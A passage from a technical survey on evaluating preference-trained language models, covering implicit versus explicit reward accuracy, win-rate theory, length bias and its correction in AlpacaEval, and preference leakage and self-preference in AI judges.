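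Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward model can learn to score correct answers above incorrect ones without learning to produce them. This undermines a popular explanation of the gap, which is that an implicit reward model has a harder job because it is also a language model and must learn to produce correct answers, which is often harder than recognizing them. An implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model can have perfect reward accuracy and still produce one only once in about 45 million.

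They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. Each prompt described a graph, the preferred answer was a valid cycle, and the rejected answer was an ordering of the points that didn't form one. With Pythia 1B as the starting model, the implicit reward model reached 99.3% accuracy on test graphs and the explicit one reached 98.0%. The implicit reward model generated no correct cycles when asked to produce them, even for graphs in its training data.

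This result separates reward accuracy from generation more clearly than any other in these studies. It also limits the argument by Swamy and colleagues, cited in the previous section, that RLHF's advantage over DPO comes from the difference between generating and verifying. Razin and colleagues accept that this difference may explain why the resulting policies differ in quality, but it can't explain why implicit rewards are less accurate on fixed pairs.

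Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on the exact tokens in an answer. Suppose, for example, that the possible answers are the single tokens "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Nope", and the only training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". A language model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. If training updates only the last layer, each step raises the logit for "Yes", lowers the one for "No", and leaves the other two unchanged. The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" therefore change by the same amount, and the model learns nothing about which is better.

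An explicit reward model behaves differently. After a small training step, the reward of a new answer changes in proportion to

$$\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_w - h_l \big\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation of a prompt with its answer and the brackets denote an inner product. If the network represents "Sure" much like "Yes" and "Nope" much like "No", training on one pair also teaches the other. Razin and colleagues prove both halves of this for one-token answers and fixed hidden representations. The implicit model stays at 50% on tokens it hasn't seen, while the explicit one can do as well as its representations allow.

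With longer answers, the implicit reward can even change in the wrong direction, because each token in the new answer interacts with each token in the training answers. When two tokens would both fit in the same place, raising the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other, so rewarding an answer can reduce the reward of its paraphrase.

The effect was large in a controlled experiment by Razin and colleagues. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the training pairs preferred answers that agreed. With the original wording of the answers, explicit and implicit reward models both got every pair right, on new prompts as well as old ones. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This is an extreme case, because the training set had only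 four agreeing and four disagreeing answers, but the result held on average across four small language models.

The results with realistic data are more mixed. Razin and colleagues started from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and separately on RewardMATH, a set of math solutions.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
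|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit rewards were more accurate when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, and the difference was very large on math. But after training on chat data, implicit rewards were almost ten points more accurate on math and code. The token-level explanation accounts for why explicit rewards would lose their advantage when the subject changes, but not for why implicit rewards would do better, and Razin and colleagues did not determine why.

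They also found that the gap between explicit and implicit rewards remained when the implicit reward had no reference term. This suggests that the reference model doesn't cause the gap, which weakens Liu and colleagues' explanation of DPO's lead on RM-Bench. Their test differs from removing the reference when scoring a finished DPO model, which discards part of what training optimized.

### Why RM-Bench gives a different answer

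A change of subject between training and test data may explain that lead better. Most of the training sets in RM-Bench's comparison consist of general chat, but math and code make up two of the four categories in its average. That resembles the one condition in which Razin and colleagues found implicit rewards clearly ahead. RMGAP instead varies the wording of correct answers, and implicit rewards did poorly when the wording changed.

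The data don't clearly support one prediction of this explanation. StackExchange contains many technical questions, so a model trained on it should face less of a change, and DPO's lead should be smallest there. The lead was 3.0 points, less than for Nectar and Chatbot Arena but more than the 2.0 points for HH-RLHF.

Sensitivity to tokens might also help on some of RM-Bench's pairs. When two answers differ by one wrong word, their hidden representations may be nearly identical, while the probability of that word can differ a lot. No one has tested this directly. Models trained on the same preference data also usually differ in epochs and regularization, so a gap of 2 to 5 points could partly reflect those differences.

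Liu and colleagues report only one average per model in the matched comparison. Splitting the same results by category would do much to settle the question. A lead confined to math and code would suggest that the change of subject explains it, while a lead in every category would need some other explanation. The order of the two methods reverses between chat and math within a single well-controlled study, so for now anyone claiming that DPO makes better or worse reward models has to specify the kind of pairs.

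## Win rates and the effect of answer length

A win rate is based on the tested model's own answers, whereas fixed-pair tests score answers the model may never write. The tester gives two models the same prompts, and a judge (a person or an AI model) compares their answers to each one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the tested model's answer, or the judge's average probability of picking it. The tester can use the same procedure for SFT, RLHF and DPO models without having to choose between implicit and explicit rewards.

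### Why win rate has a special claim

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) make the best case for win rate as a common measure. They prove that it is the only kind of score that respects both what people prefer and how often a model gives each answer.

Let $\pi$ be the tested policy, $\mu$ the comparison model, and $p(y \succ y_0|x)$ the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y_0$. A score $S$ has to meet two conditions. The first, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case: one prompt $x$, a policy that always answers $y$ and a comparison model that always answers $y_0$. The score must then be

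$$S(\pi) = h\big(p(y \succ y_0|x)\big)$$

for some strictly increasing function $h$, so an answer that wins more often scores higher. The second condition, prevalence-consistency, is about averaging. If a policy mixes two others, with weight $a$ on the first, its score must be the same mixture of their scores:

$$S\big(a\pi_1 + (1-a)\pi_2\big) = a\,S(\pi_1) + (1-a)\,S(\pi_2).$$

The same must hold for mixtures of prompt sets and mixtures of comparison models.

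Any policy is a mixture of policies that each give a single answer. Applying the second condition repeatedly therefore breaks the score into cases with one prompt and two fixed answers, and the first condition gives the value of each case. Only one formula remains:

$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\mu(\cdot|x)}\Big[h\big(p(y \succ y_0|x)\big)\Big].$$

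If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy does not meet the second condition because it gives a pair full weight even if the policy almost never generates either answer. This is consistent with the finding in the previous section that ranking accuracy and win rate can move in opposite directions.

The proof leaves $h$ open, but the choice of $h$ can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model beats the comparison model 70% of the time on every prompt, while another wins 99% of the time on half the prompts and 35% on the rest. The first has the higher ordinary win rate, 70% against 67%. If $h$ is the log-odds, the second scores higher, 1.99 against 0.85. Under the Bradley-Terry model, average log-odds equal average reward minus a constant, and RLHF maximizes reward. An ordinary win rate therefore doesn't quite measure what RLHF trains for,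 even when the reward model is perfect.

The second condition also excludes any measure of variety, because it requires a policy that alternates between two equally good answers to score the same as one that always repeats the first. Someone who cares about variety has a reason to reject the condition.

### Which training objectives track win rate

Zhang and Ranganath then ask how closely each training objective follows this score. Win rate-correspondence means that improving the objective always improves the win rate. If $O$ is the objective, with higher values better,

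$$O(\theta) > O(\theta') \;\Rightarrow\; S(\pi_\theta) > S(\pi_{\theta'}).$$

Win rate-consistency concerns only the end point: the policy that maximizes $O$ also has the highest possible win rate.

| | Correspondence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | yes, allowing for the KL penalty | yes, allowing for the KL penalty |
| DPO | no | yes, allowing for the KL penalty |
| SFT on preferred answers | no | no |

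Because the RLHF objective includes a KL penalty, a better objective value means either a higher win rate or a smaller divergence from the reference model. The best policy has the highest win rate among all policies that diverge no more than it does. "Win rate" here is the log-odds version, and in practice the preferences come from the reward model. If people disagree with the reward model, the objective can rise while their preference for the trained model falls.

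The three-answer example from the first section shows how DPO fails correspondence. Changing the probabilities from the reference model's (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) to (0.2, 0, 0.8) reduces the DPO loss to zero. If people prefer $y_1$ to either other answer 90% of the time and are indifferent between $y_2$ and $y_3$, the same change lowers the win rate against the reference model from 50% to 46%.

Sampling fresh answers from the policy throughout training doesn't fully solve this. In one of Zhang and Ranganath's counterexamples, people prefer answer $a$ to $b$ 90% of the time and $b$ to $c$ 60% of the time, and the reference model gives the three answers probabilities (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). The policy (0.60, 0.07, 0.33) has a DPO loss of 0.59, while (0.56, 0.43, 0.01) has a loss of 0.64. But the first policy also has a slightly lower win rate and a slightly larger divergence from the reference model, so a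 policy with a lower DPO loss can be worse on both of the quantities that RLHF trades off.

SFT on preferred answers has a further problem: it stops too early. Suppose a model gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time, and the good one wins 90% of direct comparisons. Against a random answer from the same model, the good answer wins 70% of the time and the bad one 30%. If developers sample pairs from this model and train it on the winners, the ideal result is a model that gives the good answer 70% of the time. It beats the original model 58% of the time, while a model that always gave the good answer would win 70%. In general, Zhang and Ranganath prove, the win rate over the starting model is

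$$0.5 + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_y\big(\text{average win probability of } y\big)\big],$$

so SFT gains more when the starting model's answers vary more in quality. The limit applies to answers sampled from the model itself. SFT on answers from experts or a stronger model can go past it.

The experiments didn't follow the order this theory predicts, which is RLHF first, DPO second and SFT last. Zhang and Ranganath fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on two datasets, OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF. They trained a judge model for each dataset, relabeled the comparisons with it and used it again for testing, so the true preferences were known. SFT did about as well as the theory predicted, and so did DPO with a strong penalty. RLHF did much worse than predicted, even when the judge replaced the learned reward model.

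Zhang and Ranganath also trained 72 variants of the RLHF objective, with different choices of $h$, penalty strength and preference estimate. On HH-RLHF, win rates over the starting model ran from 34% to 70%, and no choice was reliably best. Training loss predicted win rate well ($p < 0.001$), while none of the three design choices had a detectable relation to win rate. They conclude that successful optimization matters more than the exact objective. The result covers only variants of RLHF, so it doesn't show that the choice between RLHF, DPO and SFT is unimportant. Some correlation was likely anyway, because the training loss contains an estimate of the win rate. Because win rates varied so widely, a single disappointing RLHF run is poor evidence against RLHF.

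### Changing the comparison model can change the order

The theorem determines the form of the score but not which prompts, comparison model or judge to use. A method may lead on coding questions and trail on casual chat, and both win rates would be correct. A win rate also doesn't measure qualities that don't affect the judge's preferences. If the judge doesn't check citations, a model that invents them may score as well as one that doesn't.

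The comparison model is the easiest of these choices to overlook. Suppose a judge prefers DPO's answers to SFT's 60% of the time, RLHF's to DPO's 55%, and SFT's to RLHF's 52%. These preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so they are not transitive. Each row below gives the win rates against one comparison model.

| Comparison model | SFT | DPO | RLHF | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
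| SFT | 50% | 60% | 48% | DPO |
| DPO | 40% | 50% | 55% | RLHF |
| RLHF | 52% | 45% | 50% | SFT |

Three researchers with the same models, prompts and judge could each report a different winner.

The order of two methods can depend on the comparison model even when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, method A always writes answers with reward 0, and method B writes answers with reward 3 half the time and −2 otherwise. Against a comparison model whose answers have reward −2, A wins 88% of the time and B 75%. Against one whose answers have reward 0, A wins 50% and B 54%. The steadier method does better against a weak comparison model, and the method with better best answers does better against a stronger one. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley-Terry the best possible policy is the same for every comparison model, but policies that fall short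 of it can still change order.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much the choice of comparison model affects rankings. They ranked 20 models on the prompts of AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark, using each model in turn as the comparison model. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions.

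With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, full cycles like the one in the table appeared on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts in the first four sets of three models that Xu, Ruis and colleagues examined. They disappeared when the researchers averaged over prompts, so they were not the cause. But the win rates still didn't fit together as Bradley-Terry requires. For example, GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Deviations this small can swap the ranks of models that are close together. Violations were also most common among models of similar strength, which is a problem for comparing training methods because the trained models often have the same starting point and end up similar in strength.

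How well a ranking based on win rates agrees with human preferences depends partly on the comparison model. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 comparison models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, with five AI judges. They compared each resulting ranking with the human one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Depending on the judge, Kendall's rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.18 to 0.31 lower for the worst comparison model than for the best. When every pair of models was compared directly, the correlation was 0.18 lower with the worst judge than with the best.

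Very strong and very weak models made the worst comparison models. OpenAI's o3, the strongest in the set, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which every model loses doesn't help rank them. Even the most informative comparison model separated two models on only 61% of prompts on average, compared with 45% for o3. To detect that one model is better on 55% of the prompts that separate them, a tester needs 617 such prompts, or roughly 1,000 to 1,400 in total, which is more than Arena-Hard has.

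These problems don't always change the result. When *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, switched its comparison model to Claude Opus 4.1, the win rates shifted but the ranking stayed largely the same. But a study that compares only two or three training methods doesn't need an outside comparison model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing a new method directly with the existing one, and comparing all pairs when there are up to three models. For three models, this takes the same number of judgments as comparing each with an outside model.

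### How AlpacaEval works, and why length distorts it

AlpacaEval began as a development tool for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and later became a public leaderboard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how it compares a model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with existing answers from GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads the two answers to each instruction in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

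The judge tends to favor longer answers. Dubois and colleagues tested this by changing only the prompt, asking models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. They compared the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's usual ones. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 9.2% to 24.4%.

The weights were identical in both conditions, so neither model had become more capable. A training method that makes a model wordier than another method does can raise the model's win rate in the same way. This breaks measurement invariance if the win rate is supposed to measure the quality of the content.

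### How much of the gain is length

RLHF often makes answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations with machine-made preferences). To separate the effect of length from PPO's other effects, they sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. If PPO had only made answers longer, rewards within each group would not have risen.

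They also ran PPO with a reward that ignored content entirely,

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length and $L$ is a target length. As a further check, they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The win rates below are against the SFT model, with a panel of AI judges.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT → PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
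| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

By this measure, length accounts for 98%, 47% and 73% of the gain in reward. These are shares of the reward gain, not of the win rate. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the answers before and after PPO barely overlapped in length, which left few to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, length accounted for 85% of the gain.

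The length-only reward, which only counts tokens, produced nearly the same win rate over SFT as a learned reward model. A win rate of 58% therefore doesn't show that the policy learned anything about quality from people's preferences.

But the judges' preferences depended on more than length. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Training for length must have changed something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model learned to be more descriptive instead.

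DPO also lengthens answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on a set of Reddit summaries. The preferred answers in both datasets were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (80 tokens against 76, and 38 against 35), but DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average. Length had little or no correlation with the implicit reward on the dataset's answers, but it explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on the models' own answers. A test on fixed pairs would therefore have missed most of the problem.

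To counter this, Park and colleagues put a cost of $\alpha$ per token into the RLHF objective and repeated the DPO derivation, which gives

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\Big).$$

The extra term makes the loss smaller when the preferred answer is longer, so the model learns less from those pairs and more from pairs where the preferred answer is shorter.

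The length term made answers much shorter, but at the same $\beta$ the win rates, judged by GPT-4, didn't change significantly, rising slightly on HH-RLHF and falling slightly on the summaries. Each win rate was based on 256 answers, so the comparison could have missed a difference of several points. Park and colleagues also report gains of nearly 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on the summaries at matched length, but those runs used a smaller $\beta$ than the ordinary DPO runs, so the gains reflect both the length term and a weaker pull toward the reference model. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a different change to the DPO loss that cut length by 10% to 40% while improving performance, which also suggests that much of the extra text was unnecessary.

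None of these studies trains models with RLHF and DPO on the same data and compares how much each method lengthens answers, so they don't show which gains more from a judge's preference for longer answers. The increase in length varied widely between datasets and settings, even within one method, so a fixed deduction for RLHF or DPO would be wrong, and any correction has to be calculated from the answers being compared.

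### Correcting for length

Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. With a fixed comparison model, it simplifies to

$$\Pr(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\left(a_m + b_m\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s_m}\right) + c_m\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $a_m$ is the general strength of model $m$, $\Delta_x$ is its answer's length minus the comparison answer's, and $s_m$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The number $\gamma_x$ describes how hard the instruction is, and $c_m$ describes how strongly this affects the model. The corrected win rate drops the length term and averages over the instructions:

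$$\text{corrected win rate} = 100\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(a_m + c_m\gamma_x)\big].$$

Suppose $a_m = -0.4$, $b_m = 0.8$, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the comparison answer. Ignoring the instruction term, the model's predicted chance of winning is 55%. Correcting for length lowers it to 40%, so the model is favored only because its answer is longer.

The correction removed most of the effect of prompting. GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged from 41.9% when prompted to be concise to 51.6% when prompted to be verbose, instead of from 22.9% to 64.3%. A DPO model from Snorkel AI, which wrote answers almost twice as long as Claude 3 Opus's, had led Claude by 34.9% to 29.0%, but after the correction it trailed by 30.0% to 40.4%. A KTO model from Contextual AI also fell eight places on the leaderboard. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, a commentary on preference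 training, cites both models as examples of training that raised automatic scores without a proportional improvement in quality. They differ from Claude in much more than their training objective, though, so their fall doesn't measure the effect of DPO or KTO.

Correcting AlpacaEval for answer length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference was only borderline significant ($p = 0.07$). Xu, Ruis and colleagues found a larger improvement in 2025, from 0.81 to 0.95. Comparing every pair of models instead of using one comparison model raised the corrected figure only to 0.96, so length mattered more than the comparison model in their data. But part of their larger gain may come from using a version of the Arena ranking that already adjusts for style, since a length correction would bring AlpacaEval closer to a ranking with a similar correction.

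The method estimates $b_m$ from how the verdicts vary with length across one model's answers. If a model writes more on subjects it knows well, the regression can attribute some of the benefit of that knowledge to length and remove it. The instruction term reduces this error only to the extent that the model's strengths match the general difficulty of the prompts. Dubois and colleagues showed that someone could exploit this by cutting all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the comparison answer and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length. Penalizing large values of $b_m$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

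The corrected score is also a prediction about answers the model didn't write. GPT-4 Turbo's answers are fairly long, so for a concise model the regression estimates how it would do with longer ones. The correction raised an early version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. But when that model was asked for more detail in the prompting test, it won only 23.2% of the time.

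### When length should count

A length-corrected win rate no longer meets Zhang and Ranganath's first condition, because it can score the shorter of two answers higher even when the judge is equally likely to prefer either. The correction is designed to do this, but a tester who uses it has decided that the judge's preferences are partly wrong. The theorem can't justify that decision, because it takes those preferences as given.

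Treating extra length as a flaw is sometimes a mistake. A longer answer may include a needed explanation, a warning or a second solution, and a model that learned to add them has improved. Interconnects cites Starling Beta, a PPO-trained model that wrote longer answers than the model it started from and climbed ten places on Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes, so the extra length at least didn't put voters off. The same commentary argues that style has real value to users and that training a model to be more enjoyable is worthwhile.

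Which score to use depends on the question. A tester who wants to know which of two finished models people would prefer to use should ask people and not correct for length, since users will get the long answers too. To find out whether DPO taught a model anything besides writing longer answers than the SFT model, the tester should compare answers of similar length. Setting shorter length limits in the prompt can do this directly, without relying on a regression to estimate how shorter answers would have scored.

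An AI judge may favor longer answers more than people do. People also seem to prefer them slightly, since the longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT's human comparisons. Removing the whole effect of length would therefore remove this human preference along with the judge's excess. A better correction would fit the same regression to human votes and to the judge's verdicts on the same answers, then remove only the difference between the two length effects. This requires some human votes, but far fewer than having people judge every comparison.

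## Judges that also took part in training

A win rate is harder to interpret when the judge helped train one of the models it compares, which can easily happen when AI models supply the training data.

### Teacher, critic and judge

The same AI model can play three roles. As a teacher, it writes example answers that another model learns to reproduce through SFT. As a critic, it labels pairs of answers or grades single ones to supply the preferences for RLAIF. As a judge, it compares the finished models.

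Suppose a critic's score for an answer has two parts,

$$s(y) = q(y) + t(y),$$

where $q$ is quality that people would also recognize and $t$ is the critic's own taste, perhaps for bulleted lists or a confident tone. The critic's labels depend only on the sum, so training raises whichever part is easier to raise. If the same model then serves as judge, it counts the gain in $t$ as an improvement. A judge with an unrelated taste would not.

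This can reverse a ranking. Say an RLHF model's answers have quality 1.0 and score 0 on the critic's taste, while an RLAIF model's answers have quality 0.8 and a taste score of 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the RLHF model 55% of the time, but the critic prefers the RLAIF model 57% of the time. So the critic's verdicts don't measure quality the same way for both models.

In principle, RLAIF is the most exposed to bias from a judge that also took part in training, because it optimizes the critic's verdicts. SFT can be exposed too, because a model trained on a teacher model's answers picks up the teacher's phrasing and layout, which the teacher may favor as a judge. SFT on human-written answers avoids this. DPO's exposure depends on who labeled the preference pairs and what the starting model was trained on.

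### Measuring the leak

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured the problem in *Preference Leakage*. They describe three ways a teacher and a judge can be related. The two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other (by being fine-tuned from it or trained on its outputs), or they can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers with SFT, which gave three students per base model. They started from the pretrained versions because the public instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from another model's outputs. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the students against each other on the questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

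For a pair of teachers $i$ and $j$, let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to $i$'s student against $j$'s student. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}.$$

If a judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the first term is $(60-50)/50$, or 20%. Without ties, the second term and the score are also 20%.

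On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o and Gemini each judged two Mistral students, one trained on GPT-4o's outputs and the other on Gemini's. The students had the same starting model, prompts and training method. GPT-4o preferred its own student 55.1% of the time, while Gemini preferred that student only 36.8% of the time, so changing the judge changed the winner. The preference leakage score for this pair is 18.4%.

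| Student | Teachers and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4% | 18.4% |

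When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{W_{ii}-W_{ij}}{4A_{ij}(1-A_{ij})},$$

and the denominator is close to 1 when the students are about equally good. So the score is roughly the number of percentage points by which the win rate moves when the judges swap places. It can't show which judge is at fault, since a shift of 18 points could mean 9 points of bias in each judge or 18 in one of them. Any taste that the two judges share also cancels out. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o with Llama therefore show that the two judges agree about these students, and not that either one agrees with people.

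To find out which judges were biased, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Compared with the human verdicts, Gemini favored its own students most, GPT-4o less, and Llama least. This fits the table, where all the high scores involve Gemini. But Gemini doesn't fully explain the scores, because pairing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave averages of 10.4% and 11.7% for the two base models.

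The leak was smaller when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average leakage score over both benchmarks was 23.6% when the teachers were the judges, 8.9% with close relatives as judges (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 2.8% with older ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). Putting another model between the judge and the student reduced the leak less. When a model trained on the judge's answers wrote the answers for a new student, the score was still 19.3% to 22.3%. Mixing in data from other sources lowered the score in proportion, with no threshold below which the leak disappeared.

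The evidence from public leaderboards is much weaker. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT outputs, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, than in human votes. This is a small shift in a list of about 40 models, and three models are too few to rule out chance, though Li and colleagues call the impact substantial.

### SFT on a teacher's answers leaks more than DPO

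Li and colleagues also compared training methods, using Mistral with GPT-4o and Gemini as critics. For DPO, they first fine-tuned Mistral on answers written by people, then had each critic label pairs of answers. For in-context learning, they put four of a teacher's answers in the prompt without training on them.

| Method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
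| DPO on the critic's labels | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| In-context learning | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

Li and colleagues connect the low DPO score to earlier findings that models trained on pairs memorize less of their data. The amount of information in the data may matter too. A teacher's answer shows its style in every sentence, whereas a label only records which of two existing answers is better. When both critics choose the same answer, their students learn the same thing from that pair, so only the pairs they disagree on can make the students differ.

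*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a critic's hidden trait can pass to a student through scores alone. The average effect was about eight times as large when the critic and student were the same model as when they came from different families, and the effect across families was indistinguishable from zero.

The DPO result doesn't show how much RLAIF leaks. In reinforcement learning the policy keeps generating new answers, so training can reinforce features that the critic scores highly but that don't appear in a fixed set of preference pairs. Li and colleagues didn't measure leakage for RLAIF, so the claim that it is the most exposed method is based only on how it works and on the AlpacaFarm result below.

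These numbers mean that one judge can favor two models by different amounts. Suppose GPT-4o writes the answers for an SFT model, labels the pairs for a DPO model first trained on human-written answers, and then judges both. The bias probably favors SFT, so a win for DPO would be convincing, but a win for SFT would need confirmation from another judge. If DPO starts from that SFT model instead, as it usually does, both models carry GPT-4o's style and much of the bias should cancel. If people wrote the SFT answers, only the DPO model has learned from the judge. The 5.2% for DPO is also small compared with the effect of rewriting the judges' prompts, which raised the SFT score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%.

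Li and colleagues tried to remove the bias using pairs of answers that people had already judged, where one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4. Their measure, error bias, is how often the judge picks the student's answer when people preferred the other one, minus how often it makes the opposite mistake.

| Correction | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
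| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One overall correction for bias | 20.7 |
| A separate correction for each kind of comparison | 7.3 |

Only the last correction helped much, and it needs a held-out set of similar comparisons. In another experiment, rewriting answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Paraphrasing had no such benefit in the test above, so rewriting isn't a reliable fix.

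### A judge's preference for its own writing

Leakage is related to self-preference, in which a judge favors its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) describes earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that models better at recognizing their own text also favored it more. Leakage doesn't seem to need recognition. When Li and colleagues asked judges which of two answers came from their own student, the judges were right 30% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the text does contain traces of which student wrote it. The judges' inability to identify those traces may be why telling them to be impartial didn't work.

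Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers are often better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures only how much more likely a judge is to favor its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from another model.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how badly the obvious measure can mislead. They had judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families, though no judge saw its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16.0 points more support than it gave other families' answers on average, and the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.4 points less. Qwen looks biased and Yi looks fair. But Qwen was the strongest family and Yi the weakest. Comparing judges on the same answers removes this difference:

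| Answers from | Support from same-family judge | Average support from other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

The other two families had differences of 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma). The average across all the families, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in an AlpacaEval top ten.

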